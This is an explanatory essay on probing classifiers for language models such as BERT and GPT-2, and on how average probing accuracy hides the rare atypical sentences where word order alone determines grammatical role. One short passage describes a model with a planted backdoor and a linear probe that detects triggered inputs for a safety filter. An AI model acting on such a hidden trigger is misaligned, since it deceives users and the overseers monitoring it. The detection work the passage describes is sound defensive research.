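# Why average probing accuracy can mislead about what language models represent, and why atypical cases matter

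## Probes and what their accuracy is taken to show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a language model's internal vectors. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a noun is the subject or object of its clause, or it may concern the world, such as where a city is. Training changes only the probe, not the language model. When the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, researchers commonly say that the model "encodes" or "represents" the property.

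In his critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traced probing to two groups who trained classifiers on word vectors in 2015. The method was a response to the opacity of neural networks. A model's vectors are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them, and a good score on a translation test doesn't show what information they contain. A probe measures something narrower, which is how accurately a classifier can predict a particular property from the vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks.

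### From words to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of similar steps called layers. Before the first layer, the model splits the text into tokens (whole words or fragments of words) and looks up each token's static embedding, a vector (list of numbers) stored in a fixed table. The table has a single entry for "chef", so the word starts with the same vector in a cookery book and in a crime report.

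Static embeddings hold more information than one might expect, because training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the best-known example, from Word2Vec, an older system that had only static vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Static embeddings also capture some grammar, since the difference between the vectors for "walk" and "walked" is parallel to the difference between those for "swim" and "swam". But a static embedding cannot hold any information about the particular sentence in which the word appears.

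Each layer updates the vector of every token with information from other tokens in the text. The result is a contextual embedding, such as the vector for "chef" in this sentence at a given layer. A model with twelve layers produces twelve contextual embeddings for each token.

Two models recur in this literature, BERT and GPT-2. Google released BERT in 2018 and trained it to fill in masked words using the context on both sides. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and trained it to predict the next word using only the words before it. BERT's base version and GPT-2's smallest version each have 12 layers, and both models are tiny by 2026 standards. But *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) pointed out that most of what researchers know about how transformers encode linguistic information comes from studies of early models like these.

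### Training a probe on one sentence

*When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) uses the example sentence "The chef chopped the onion". A researcher might want to know whether the vector for "chef" at layer 6 of BERT encodes the word's grammatical role, which is whether it is the subject or the object of its clause.

The raw material is a treebank, a collection of sentences in which annotators have marked the grammatical structure. The researcher runs each sentence through BERT, saves the layer-6 vector of every subject noun and every object noun, and attaches the right label to each. In BERT's base version such a vector, *h*, has 768 entries. The simplest probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

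p(subject) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until subject nouns get probabilities near 1 and object nouns get probabilities near 0. The researcher then freezes the probe and measures its probing accuracy, the share of nouns in held-out sentences that it classifies correctly. The researcher repeats this with a new probe for each layer, and often with one more for the static embeddings.

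Suppose that vectors had only two entries, that "chef" were (2, 0.5) and "onion" (−1, 0.5), and that training had produced weights of 1 and −1 with a constant of zero. The total for "chef" is 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 that it is the subject. The total for "onion" is −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18, so the probe classifies both nouns correctly.

Suppose those vectors were static embeddings. The probe would then receive the same two vectors for "The onion chopped the chef" and would again pick "chef" as the subject, this time wrongly. A probe on static embeddings can still learn which words tend to be subjects, and that is enough for a respectable score on ordinary text, where "chef" is much more likely than "onion" to be the subject of "chopped".

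In Belinkov's formal definition, *f* is the language model, *f_l(x)* is its vector for input *x* at layer *l*, and the probe *g* maps that vector to a predicted property *z*. The score depends on the probe, the model, the data that trained the model, and the labelled data that trained and tested the probe. Reports of probing results tend to mention only the model. Belinkov imagined an experiment that yields a score of 87.8 and asked whether that is high or low, which nobody can tell without something to compare it with. Belinkov also observed that researchers had hardly studied how the make-up of the probing data affects the result.

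### Three claims behind one score

Researchers have offered high scores as evidence for three increasingly strong claims: that a probe can predict the property from the layer, that the layer represents the property itself, and that the model uses it. They have not always distinguished these claims. Belinkov found that researchers wrote about the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information, often without defining these terms.

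Predictability is a statistical matter. One can treat a probe as an estimate of the mutual information between the property *z* and the vector *h*:

I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

Here H(z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the vector, and H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the nouns in a test set are subjects, H(z) is one bit, and a vector that always determined whether the noun was a subject would carry the full bit. Accuracy well above chance on held-out text is good evidence that the vector carries some information about the property, at least for text of that kind. But correlation is enough for a vector to carry information in this sense. The word "chef", for example, carries information about whether a noun is a subject, because chefs more often do things than have things done to them.

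A layer represents grammatical role as such if its vector tracks the role itself, and would still track it if the role occurred without the features that usually accompany it. Harding's (2023) *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* applies the philosophical notion of representation to this kind of research, and Yetman's (2025) *Representation in large language models* makes a similar proposal with four conditions. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman holds that the four conditions together are sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary. A probing score bears only on the first condition.

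Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. A traveller uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents only the streets. A probe, however, could extract either kind of information. Yetman calls behaviour "robust" if it survives small changes in the surrounding conditions, including changes that never actually occur. Accuracy on ordinary sentences provides little evidence of this robustness.

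Researchers trained probes on Meta's Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures, and took the probes' success as evidence of something like an internal map and timeline. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis with static word vectors in place of the model's activations. Static vectors involve no processing of the input, so anything a probe predicts from them comes from word associations alone. Probes on these vectors explained 50 to 59 percent of the variance in coordinates and 42 to 57 percent of the variance in year of death. Probes on Llama-2 did considerably better, so its layers add something, but much of the advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Barenholtz concluded that successful decoding is not enough to distinguish a representation of a property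 from fixed associations between words.

The claim that the model uses the property is causal, and probing is not designed to test it. Researchers train the probe after the model, on a different task, and the model's own output never enters the calculation. A layer may therefore hold what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, which remains from earlier steps but which no later step uses. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as removing the information from the vector and checking whether the model's output changes. Belinkov's review describes studies of this kind that reached opposite conclusions.

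The weakest claim is still enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. A linear probe distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly. A safety filter could use such a probe to raise an alarm without any account of the mechanism. Low scores also need cautious interpretation, because the information may be present in a form that the probe is too simple to extract.

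### The layer profile and the pipeline reading

A layer profile plots a probe's score at each layer. The natural interpretation is that it shows where in the model a property becomes available. For example, if accuracy on grammatical role climbs between layers 3 and 7, the model presumably computes grammatical roles in those layers.

The most influential reading of this kind came from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. Older language software worked as a pipeline. It labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom, and finally linked pronouns to the things they stood for. Tenney and colleagues ran eight such tasks on the 24-layer version of BERT. They gave each probe access to one layer and all the layers below it, and recorded how many points the score gained with each added layer. Writing Δ(l) for the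 gain at layer *l*, they summarised each task by an "expected layer":

E[l] = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l), summed over layers 1 to 24

The tasks followed roughly the textbook order, with tagging parts of speech earliest and linking pronouns to their referents late. Many researchers took this as a sign that BERT had learned, from raw text, the stages that engineers used to build by hand.

An expected layer is an average, so it can fall at a layer where accuracy doesn't improve. If a task's only gains are six points at layer 2 and two points at layer 10, its expected layer is 4. Tenney and colleagues saw that easy examples were affecting their results. For many tasks the largest gains came in the first few layers, which they attributed to "heuristic shortcuts", and the probe already labeled 89 percent of parts of speech correctly from the static embeddings. They also warned that finding a pattern with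 a probe does not show how the model uses it.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the earlier measurements but disputed their interpretation. They sorted the test examples by context length, which is how much of the text is needed to answer correctly. Within every band of length, parsing had a lower expected layer than recognising names. But when they compared parsing examples with long contexts to name examples with short ones, the order reversed. By varying the mix of lengths, they could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks from the same model. The layer profile therefore depends on the test set as well as the model, and changing the test set alone can change the conclusions drawn about the model.

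Researchers still use layer profiles but draw more modest conclusions from them. Li and Subramani computed them for 25 models, up to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A word's identity was easy to predict in early layers and grew harder to predict with depth, while its inflection (plural or singular, past or present) stayed predictable in nearly every layer.

### The puzzle of word order

By 2021, researchers had concluded from probing studies that BERT and related models represented a good deal of grammar. Yet scrambling the words mostly did not cripple these models, even though English grammar depends heavily on word order.

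Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested BERT-style models on tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. On five of six yes-or-no tasks, between 75 and 90 percent of the correct answers stayed the same after the researchers shuffled the words of one sentence in the input. On the sixth, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to about chance. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, shuffled the words within the sentences used for a BERT-style model's initial training. After a final round of training on each task with normal text, that model scored only 3.3 points lower on average than one trained on normal text throughout.

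The probes were no better at distinguishing the two models. On one probing task, predicting the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, the model trained on shuffled sentences scored 40 percent and the normal one 36. Either grammar depends less on word order than linguists suppose, or a probe can score well on a grammar task without detecting any grammar. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) partly explained this result. It found that models trained on shuffled text retain traces of the original order, and that a variety of tasks outside GLUE do require word order. It did not explain why ordinary probing had registered so little of the difference between the models.

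Papadimitriou and colleagues pointed out that in most sentences, word order repeats what the words already reveal. Anyone who hears "chopped", "chef" and "onion" in any order can guess that the chef did the chopping, and so can a probe that has only the static embeddings. Sentences in which word order determines grammatical role are rare, so a test set of ordinary text contains few of them. When the researchers scored those sentences separately, the early layers of BERT no longer appeared to represent grammatical role reliably. They concluded that "considering probing accuracy on the *average* task may be misleading".

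## How an average score hides rare cases

Papadimitriou and colleagues' warning about averages comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose a researcher sorts the nouns in a test set into two groups. A typical case is a noun whose true role is the one the word alone would suggest, such as "chef" as the subject of "chopped". An atypical case is a noun whose true role is the opposite, such as "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef". If *p* is the share of typical cases, then

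average accuracy = p × (accuracy on typical cases) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on atypical cases)

Suppose *p*, the share of nouns that have the role the word suggests, is 0.87, which is plausible for English. A classifier that uses only the word and always predicts that role gets every typical case right and every atypical case wrong, so it scores 87 percent without any information about the sentence. If half the nouns are subjects, random guessing would score 50 percent, so 87 percent looks strong.

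Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each layer of a model. Accuracy on typical cases is 95 percent at every layer, while accuracy on atypical cases rises from 10 percent at the first layer to 80 percent at the last. The average is 0.87 × 95 + 0.13 × 10, or 84 percent, at the first layer and 0.87 × 95 + 0.13 × 80, or 93 percent, at the last. The average rises only 9 points, even though accuracy on the nouns that require context rises 70. Someone who saw only the averages would probably conclude that the first layer already had most of the information. These numbers are invented, but Papadimitriou and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT.

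The average alone doesn't determine the separate accuracies on typical and atypical cases, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. An average of 90 percent could mean 100 percent on typical cases and 23 percent on atypical ones, or 88.5 percent on typical cases and 100 percent on atypical ones. A 2-point fall on typical cases is also enough to offset a 13-point rise on atypical ones in the average.

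### How often the words give away the subject

The value of 0.87 comes from *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues, 2023), which measured how often people can work out who did what from the words alone. The researchers took clauses from a treebank of English web text and reduced each one to its verb, subject noun and object noun. They removed any endings that gave away the roles, shuffled the two nouns, and asked native speakers to click on the one that did the action. In the practice item, "chewed bone dog", the right answer was "dog".

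The researchers ran four versions of this experiment in English, with a total of 309 people, and average scores ranged from 88 to 90 percent. In Russian, 79 native speakers averaged 87 percent. Russian normally marks subjects and objects with case endings and has flexible word order, but the participants saw neither the endings nor the order.

To cover more languages, the researchers trained small neural classifiers on static word vectors for the verb and the two nouns. Median accuracy across 30 languages was 87 percent, ranging from 65 percent on a Chinese corpus to 99 percent on a Hungarian one. This median doesn't isolate the effect of word meaning as well as the human scores do, because the vectors represented words as they appeared in the text. In languages with case endings, the classifier therefore had grammatical information as well as word meanings. Accuracy averaged 89 percent in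 those languages and 82 percent in the others.

The English experiments also excluded every clause with a pronoun as subject or object, because forms like "he" and "him" reveal which role the word has. This removed 85 percent of the clauses in the initial sample. In a follow-up, the researchers tested some of these clauses by asking people to place the words on either side of the verb. People got 92 percent right when they saw the pronoun in its original form, but only 84 percent when they saw both forms ("he/him").

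A probe that reads one noun's static embedding has even less information than these participants, because it lacks the verb and the other noun. Mahowald and colleagues give the example of "baffled", "map" and "traveler". Travelers usually do things and maps usually have things done to them, but anyone who sees all three words will guess that the map baffled the traveler. For a probe that reads only "traveler", the noun is atypical because it is the object here. The right value of *p* therefore depends on the classifier's input, and researchers need to measure it for each test set. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained a probe on static embeddings and counted a noun as typical if that probe predicted its true role. Under this rule, *p* is the static probe's accuracy.

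### Typical, reversible and atypical cases

People guessed 87 percent of clauses correctly, but some of those guesses were probably luck, so the share of atypical clauses may be higher than the remaining 13 percent. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) made a similar inference from accuracy in the preprint of the same study, *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, concluding that speakers need grammatical cues in "at most 10-15%" of sentences. The published abstract gives only "a minority", which is safer.

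Consider "Ray helped Lu". Either person could have helped the other, so the words favour neither reading. Linguists call such a sentence reversible. Someone who sees only the shuffled words can do no better than flip a coin, and will be right half the time. If a share *r* of clauses is reversible and all the rest are typical, then

share guessed correctly = (1 − r) + r/2 = 1 − r/2

A score of 87 percent then means that *r* is 26 percent, so the words don't determine the roles in about a quarter of clauses. That is twice the 13 percent one might infer from the error rate, and none of the clauses are atypical.

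Real text contains both kinds of clause. If *a* is the share of atypical clauses and *r* is the share that readers get right half the time, the error rate is a + r/2, while the share of clauses in which a reader needs the grammar is a + r. An error rate of 13 percent therefore puts that share between 13 and 26 percent, so the preprint's range is closer to a minimum than a maximum. However, Mahowald and colleagues regard their scores as lower bounds, because a reader of the full text also has the rest of the sentence and everything before it to help. Careless clicks would also have lowered the scores.

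The results for individual items give a rough idea of the mix. In English, people did worse than chance on only about 5 percent of items, the clauses whose words suggest the wrong reading. If 5 percent of clauses are atypical and the overall error rate is 11 percent, then about 12 percent are reversible and 83 percent typical. This estimate is too simple because it assumes that everyone gets every atypical clause wrong, but a count of animate and inanimate nouns suggests a similar mix. Of 1,090 English clauses, 88 had two animate nouns ("Petrarch greets Laura") and 48 had an inanimate subject with an animate object ("shops have owners"). People found the second group hardest.

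Researchers have long used reversible sentences to study aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *Using lexical semantic cues to mitigate interference effects during real-time sentence processing* describes a classic experiment by Caramazza and Zurif, in which people with Broca's aphasia matched sentences to pictures. They had little trouble with "The book that the girl is reading is yellow", but that doesn't show that they could follow the grammar, because books can't read. Testing their grammar requires a reversible sentence like "The cat that the dog is biting is black", in which either animal could be doing the biting.

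A classifier that relies only on the words will score close to 100 percent on typical cases, 50 percent on reversible ones and zero on atypical ones. We would therefore expect a probe to score 50 percent on reversible sentences if the layer held no information about structure. The same score on strongly atypical sentences would mean that something was already counteracting the bias from the word itself. Sorting nouns into only typical and atypical groups hides this difference. If a static probe gives a noun a 51 percent chance of being a subject, the noun counts as typical when it is a subject and atypical when it is an object, even though the word provides almost no evidence for either role.

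### The older example of subject–verb agreement

Researchers had run into the same problem several years earlier when they tested whether neural networks could make verbs agree with their subjects. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call a noun like this an attractor. Most sentences don't have one, and in those a network can do well by making the verb agree with the most recent noun.

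Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They trained the whole network on the task rather than a probe, but an average score can hide rare cases in the same way. The network made errors in only 0.83 percent of cases. A second version saw only the common nouns before the verb, without the verbs and function words that show how a sentence fits together, and still made errors in only 4.2 percent of cases.

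The two networks' error rates differed much more on sentences whose last noun before the verb was an attractor. The full network's error rate was 6.5 percent for singular subjects and 5.4 percent for plural ones, while the noun-only version's was 46.4 percent. The gap was about 40 points on these sentences but little more than 3 points in the average. With four attractors, the full network got 17.6 percent wrong and the noun-only networks up to 84 percent, far worse than guessing.

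The average hid so much because attractors are rare. According to *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), 95 percent of the subject–verb pairs in the Wikipedia corpus had no attractor and only 0.25 percent had three or more. Linzen and colleagues also trained a network only to predict the next word, as language models do. It chose the wrong verb form in 6.78 percent of cases overall, but did worse than chance on the hardest cases.

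An average can also hide accuracy rising on some cases while it falls on others. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested whether small language models preferred "is" or "are" at different points in training. At first the models nearly always preferred "is", the more common word, so they did well on singular subjects and badly on plural ones. Then accuracy rose sharply for most plural subjects, while it fell sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural noun, as in "The athlete near the bikes is". The models seemed to have moved from favouring the more common verb to agreeing with the noun just before it. The average improved little until the later part of this period, and it did not reveal that one group was getting worse.

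Newer and much larger models still have trouble with attractors on some tests. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested seven openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters, including two versions of Google's Gemma 4. They checked whether each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a matching ungrammatical one. On an established set of such pairs, an attractor inside a relative clause (such as "who had shoved most sergeants") lowered accuracy by a median of 22.3 points. The drop shrank to 4 points when they began with a statement that the sentence that followed was grammatically acceptable, so much of the difficulty may come from how they measured the preference.

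In their main experiment, White and Arase replaced common words with very rare ones in 67 kinds of sentence pair. Average accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. But on one kind of passive sentence it fell by 15 points, because the models had to know whether a rare verb could take an object. On agreement across a relative clause it rose by 8 points. White and Arase think it rose because familiar sequences such as "sergeants have" pull a model towards the wrong verb, and the rare words replaced them with unfamiliar ones such as "zombis have".

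### The price of splitting a test set

The obvious remedy is to report typical and atypical cases separately, but this leaves few atypical cases to measure. For answers that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy *s* on *n* items as

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and a 95 percent confidence interval as the accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 1,000 nouns and an average of 90 percent, the margin is about 2 points either way. If 130 of those nouns are atypical and the probe gets half of them right, the margin on that group is about 9 points. Halving it would take four times as many atypical nouns, which means a test set of 4,000. Linzen and colleagues kept 90 percent of their 1.35 million examples for testing so that they would have enough of the rarer constructions.

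A margin of 9 points is small compared with a climb from 10 to 80 percent, but it makes smaller steps between neighbouring layers hard to interpret. If each layer's accuracy on 130 atypical nouns is near 50 percent, treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of about 12 points on their difference. Miller recommends comparing scores item by item when both come from the same test. If the two layers' results have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the margin to about 9 points. But nouns from the same passage may not be independent, and ignoring that can make the margin too small. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the items were independent.

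The simple formula is also unreliable for small groups. In simulations with 100 items, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula fails when a classifier gets every item wrong, which could easily happen with atypical nouns at an early layer. For zero correct out of 130, it gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from zero to about 3 percent. Small groups also make worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever subgroup scores lowest, harder to interpret, because the lowest of several noisy scores is likely to be low partly by chance.

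## Splitting natural sentences by whether the words give away the answer

The warning about averages is based on the first experiment in the 2022 paper by Papadimitriou and colleagues. They trained ordinary probes on natural English sentences and changed only how they reported the results. The method came from their 2021 study, which had found that the probe's predictions depended on more than grammar.

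### The 2021 study of subjects in 24 languages

In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) studied multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on text in many languages. For each of 24 languages, they took 1,012 subject nouns and 1,012 object nouns from treebank clauses that had both a subject and an object. They trained a separate probe for each language and layer, 312 in all. Accuracy was highest in layers 7 to 10, where it passed 90 percent for most languages. This is a conventional layer profile, and it averages over typical and atypical nouns.

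The researchers were more interested in nouns unlike those in the training set, such as "man" in "The man slept", which has a subject but no object. English treats "man" as a subject here, while Basque gives such nouns the same case ending as objects. Hindi and Urdu partly follow the Basque pattern. Probes trained on any of these three languages were more likely to classify such nouns as objects than probes trained on other languages. The probes also transferred between languages, averaging 83 percent accuracy at layer 10 when tested on a language they weren't trained on.

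The researchers also found that, at layer 10, being animate (a person or an animal, say) raised a noun's probability of being classified as a subject by 16 percent, even after they controlled for its true role. The probes gave no clear classification for the subjects of passive sentences, such as "lawyer" in "The lawyer was chased by a cat". So even in the layers where the probes were most accurate, they had not learned a purely grammatical distinction. Favoring animate nouns improves accuracy on ordinary text because the subjects of transitive verbs tend to be animate. The 2021 study did not determine how much of the accuracy at each layer came from preferences like this.

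### What the 2022 experiment did

For the follow-up, Papadimitriou and colleagues switched to English and probed BERT's base version and the smallest GPT-2. The training set had 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns. The data came from two English treebanks, GUM and EWT, according to Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald's three-page version of the study, *When classifying arguments, BERT doesn't care about word order*.

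Each probe was a perceptron with 64 hidden units, a small neural network that is somewhat more flexible than the weighted sum described earlier. It computes 64 different weighted sums of the vector's entries, passes each through a simple nonlinear function *g*, and then takes a weighted sum of the results:

p(subject) = σ(w · g(Uh + c) + b)

Here *h* is again the noun's vector, *U* is a table of 64 × 768 weights, and *c* and *b* are constants. The probe therefore has about 49,000 adjustable numbers and 1,728 training nouns. The researchers trained every probe for 20 passes through the data.

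They trained one probe for each of the 12 layers and one for "layer 0", where the model has added information about the word's position but has not yet mixed in any other words. They trained another probe on the static embeddings, without the position information. This static probe sorted the test nouns into typical and atypical, using a probability of 0.5 to divide subject-like words from object-like ones. "Umbrella" is presumably object-like, so it would be typical in "The man held the umbrella" and atypical in "The umbrella protected the man".

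The results appear in a graph, with no table of values. For each layer, it shows the average probability the probe gave that a noun was a subject, for typical subjects, typical objects, atypical subjects and atypical objects. The probes separated typical subjects from typical objects about equally well in every layer. For atypical nouns, probes on the early layers relied on the word itself and got the role wrong. Predictions shifted towards the correct role over the first half of the network, but became accurate only after the middle layers. Results for GPT-2 were similar.

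An average over typical and atypical nouns would have hidden most of this shift. Papadimitriou and colleagues wrote that the average would show only "a very moderate change in accuracy through layers".

The graph shows average probability, which can differ from accuracy. Suppose a probe gives six atypical subjects a probability of 0.55 each and four others 0.05 each. The average is 0.35, well below 0.5, even though the probe has classified six of the ten correctly. The layer at which a line on the graph crosses 0.5 is therefore only a rough guide to where the probe starts getting most atypical nouns right. The paper also doesn't give the number of test nouns, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the atypical group.

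GPT-2's results also can't mean quite the same thing as BERT's, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. In "The umbrella protected the man", its vector for "umbrella" can't reflect the verb or the other noun, which come later. A probe that correctly classifies "umbrella" as a subject must be relying on something else, such as the absence of an earlier verb or the word's position near the start. BERT's vector for the same word can reflect the whole sentence. In either model, success on atypical nouns shows that the vector contains information beyond the word's identity, but doesn't identify that information. To find out what it is, the researchers ran two further experiments, one that swapped subjects with objects and one that scrambled the words.

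### A split defined by the probe's own errors

A noun is atypical if the static probe gets it wrong, so by definition the static probe's accuracy is 100 percent on typical nouns and 0 percent on atypical ones. These figures would be the same for any model and any probe. Because the static probe starts at zero on atypical nouns, accuracy on them can only go up.

Some of the rise would happen even if later layers added no context. A probe with 49,000 parameters and 1,728 training examples will make some mistakes that have little to do with the words themselves. For example, "teacher" might appear in the training set three times as an object and never as a subject. The static probe might then treat "teacher" as object-like, so "teacher" in "The teacher praised the pupil" would be classed as atypical, even though no English speaker would find it surprising as a subject.

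Suppose a test set has 1,000 nouns, and the static probe gets 870 right and 130 wrong. For 90 of those 130, the word suggests the wrong role. The other 40 give little evidence either way, and the probe misjudged them because of noise. A second probe that also sees only the words, but has independent noise, would get the same 90 wrong and about half of the 40 right. Its accuracy on the atypical group would be about 20 out of 130, or 15 percent. On a graph, accuracy would appear to rise from 0 to 15 percent, and a reader might mistake this for the first sign of grammatical information.

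The same thing happens in reverse among the typical nouns. If the first probe got 40 of those right by luck, the second will get about 20 of them wrong, and its accuracy on the typical group will be 98 percent instead of 100. Its overall accuracy is still 87 percent. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any group selected for extreme scores. The 15 percent figure depends on the noise being independent. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained their probes on the same set of nouns, so an accident like the one with "teacher" could cause the same error in several probes, and the spurious rise would then be smaller.

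Noise of this kind can't explain a rise well above 50 percent on the atypical nouns. Even if the static probe had been guessing on all 130 of them and got every one wrong, a second probe that also guessed would get only about half right. To do better from words alone, the second probe would have to be much better than the static probe at extracting the information in them. That is conceivable, since the static probe may have been poorly trained, or an early layer may present the same information in a form that is easier to use. But suppose a later probe gets 80 percent of the atypical nouns and 95 percent of the typical ones right, which is 93 percent overall. In the English experiments described earlier, people who saw the verb and both nouns averaged only 88 to 90 percent. It is hard to believe that a small classifier could do better than they did from one noun alone, so context is a much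 better explanation.

So the main finding holds, because selection can't explain why probes on the higher layers classify atypical nouns accurately. The early part of the curve is less certain. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe the information as building up gradually through the first half of the network, but some of the first steps may be regression to the mean.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a similar selection effect in tests of whole models. They trained simple classifiers on one model's vectors, removed every test item that the classifiers reliably got right, and ran 18 models on what remained. Before filtering, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on a test, with three possible answers, of whether one sentence follows from another. After filtering with the strongest model,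 none scored above 45 percent. Models did especially badly when the filtering had used the same underlying model. Phang and colleagues point out that if the filtering classifiers are as capable as the models under test, all the models should score at chance on the remaining items. A low score on such a set therefore partly reflects how the researchers chose the items.

They also found that filtering left a disproportionate share of items on which human annotators disagreed. Splitting nouns by the static probe's errors probably concentrates treebank mistakes in the atypical group in the same way. If annotators had mislabelled 10 of the 1,000 nouns, the static probe would classify about 9 of them correctly, but the wrong labels would make those answers count as errors and put the nouns in the atypical group. A probe that tracked the true role could then score at most about 93 percent on that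 group.

Researchers could fix this fairly easily by using one static probe to sort the nouns and a second, trained on different sentences, to provide the baseline. The second probe's accuracy on the atypical group would show how much of the rise comes from selection. They could also keep only the nouns that the static probe classified with high confidence, for instance those with a probability below 0.2 or above 0.8, though this would leave even fewer atypical cases.

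### Sorting by animacy instead

The abstract of the 2022 paper describes the atypical natural examples as sentences "with inanimate subjects or animate objects", but the method section defines them by the static probe's threshold and doesn't mention animacy.

The two definitions overlap a good deal. In *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) took 486 natural sentences from the 2022 study and used BERT's vectors to predict how people would rate each subject and object on 65 features of meaning. Subjects scored higher on features such as "Human", "Body" and "Biomotion" (roughly, moving like a living thing). A simple classifier using the most useful predicted ratings correctly identified whether a noun was a subject or an object 80 percent of the time. Context may have raised that figure, because the ratings came from contextual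 embeddings.

But the definitions don't always match. "Company" is inanimate, yet companies buy, sell and announce things, so a static probe may well classify the word as subject-like. In "The company bought the house", "company" would then be typical by the probe's rule and atypical by animacy. "Suspect" refers to a person, but a static probe could classify it as object-like because it is often the object of verbs like "arrest" and "question".

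Sorting by animacy would avoid the selection effect, because the labels exist before anyone trains a probe, and noise in the probe can't move a noun from one group to the other. The static probe's accuracy on inanimate subjects and animate objects would then be a real measurement. If it were 35 percent, perhaps because the probe had learned that words for companies are often subjects, a second static probe would score about the same. A clear rise above 35 percent at a later layer would then need an explanation other than the selection effect.

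The 2021 study had already examined animacy in this way and found that animate nouns were more likely to be classified as subjects whatever their true role. It reported that analysis only for layer 10, so it doesn't show how the effect changes across layers, but it does suggest that word meaning still influences the probe after the model has incorporated context. *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking* (2026) offers related evidence from other models. Its probes predicted animacy separately for subjects and objects, using balanced sets of 2,000 training examples per class. They were highly accurate on the models' final layers, so animacy was still easy to decode after the models had processed the whole sentence. A probe for grammatical role could therefore use animacy in late layers as well as early ones.

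Animacy is only one lexical cue to grammatical role, so splitting sentences by animacy would miss words like "suspect" that lean towards one role for other reasons. Someone also has to label the words for animacy, which can be hard. Chronis and colleagues give examples such as a clock that sings the hour.

### What a wrong answer from an early layer means

If a probe on layer 2 labels "umbrella" an object in "The umbrella protected the man", and makes the same kind of mistake on most atypical nouns, its high average score is not good evidence that layer 2 represents grammatical role. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrated the general problem by testing probes for a property that the vectors did not contain. When the property was uncorrelated with anything in the vectors, the probes scored about 50 percent, as they should. As the researchers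 strengthened its correlation with a feature that the vectors did contain, the probes' accuracy rose, although the property was still absent.

The experiment doesn't establish that layer 2 has no information about grammatical role, because the researchers balanced the probes' training set between subjects and objects but not between typical and atypical nouns. If 87 percent of the 1,728 training nouns were typical, only about 225 were atypical. A probe could get some 1,500 training nouns right from the words alone, so training would have done little to make it use other information. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes trained on sets balanced between positive and negative examples often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompanied the property being probed.

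A probe can miss information that is present in a vector. Suppose the layer-2 vector for "umbrella" has just two entries: −2, because the word is object-like, and 0.2, a faint signal that it is the subject of this sentence. If training has given these entries weights of 1 and 3, the total is −2 + 0.6 = −1.4, and the probability of "subject" is 0.20. With weights of 1 and 15, the same vector would give a total of −2 + 3 = 1 and a probability of 0.73. A probe with enough data and training would eventually learn to weight the second entry heavily, since it is the only signal that fits every noun, but a probe may not have learned this after 20 passes through 1,728 nouns.

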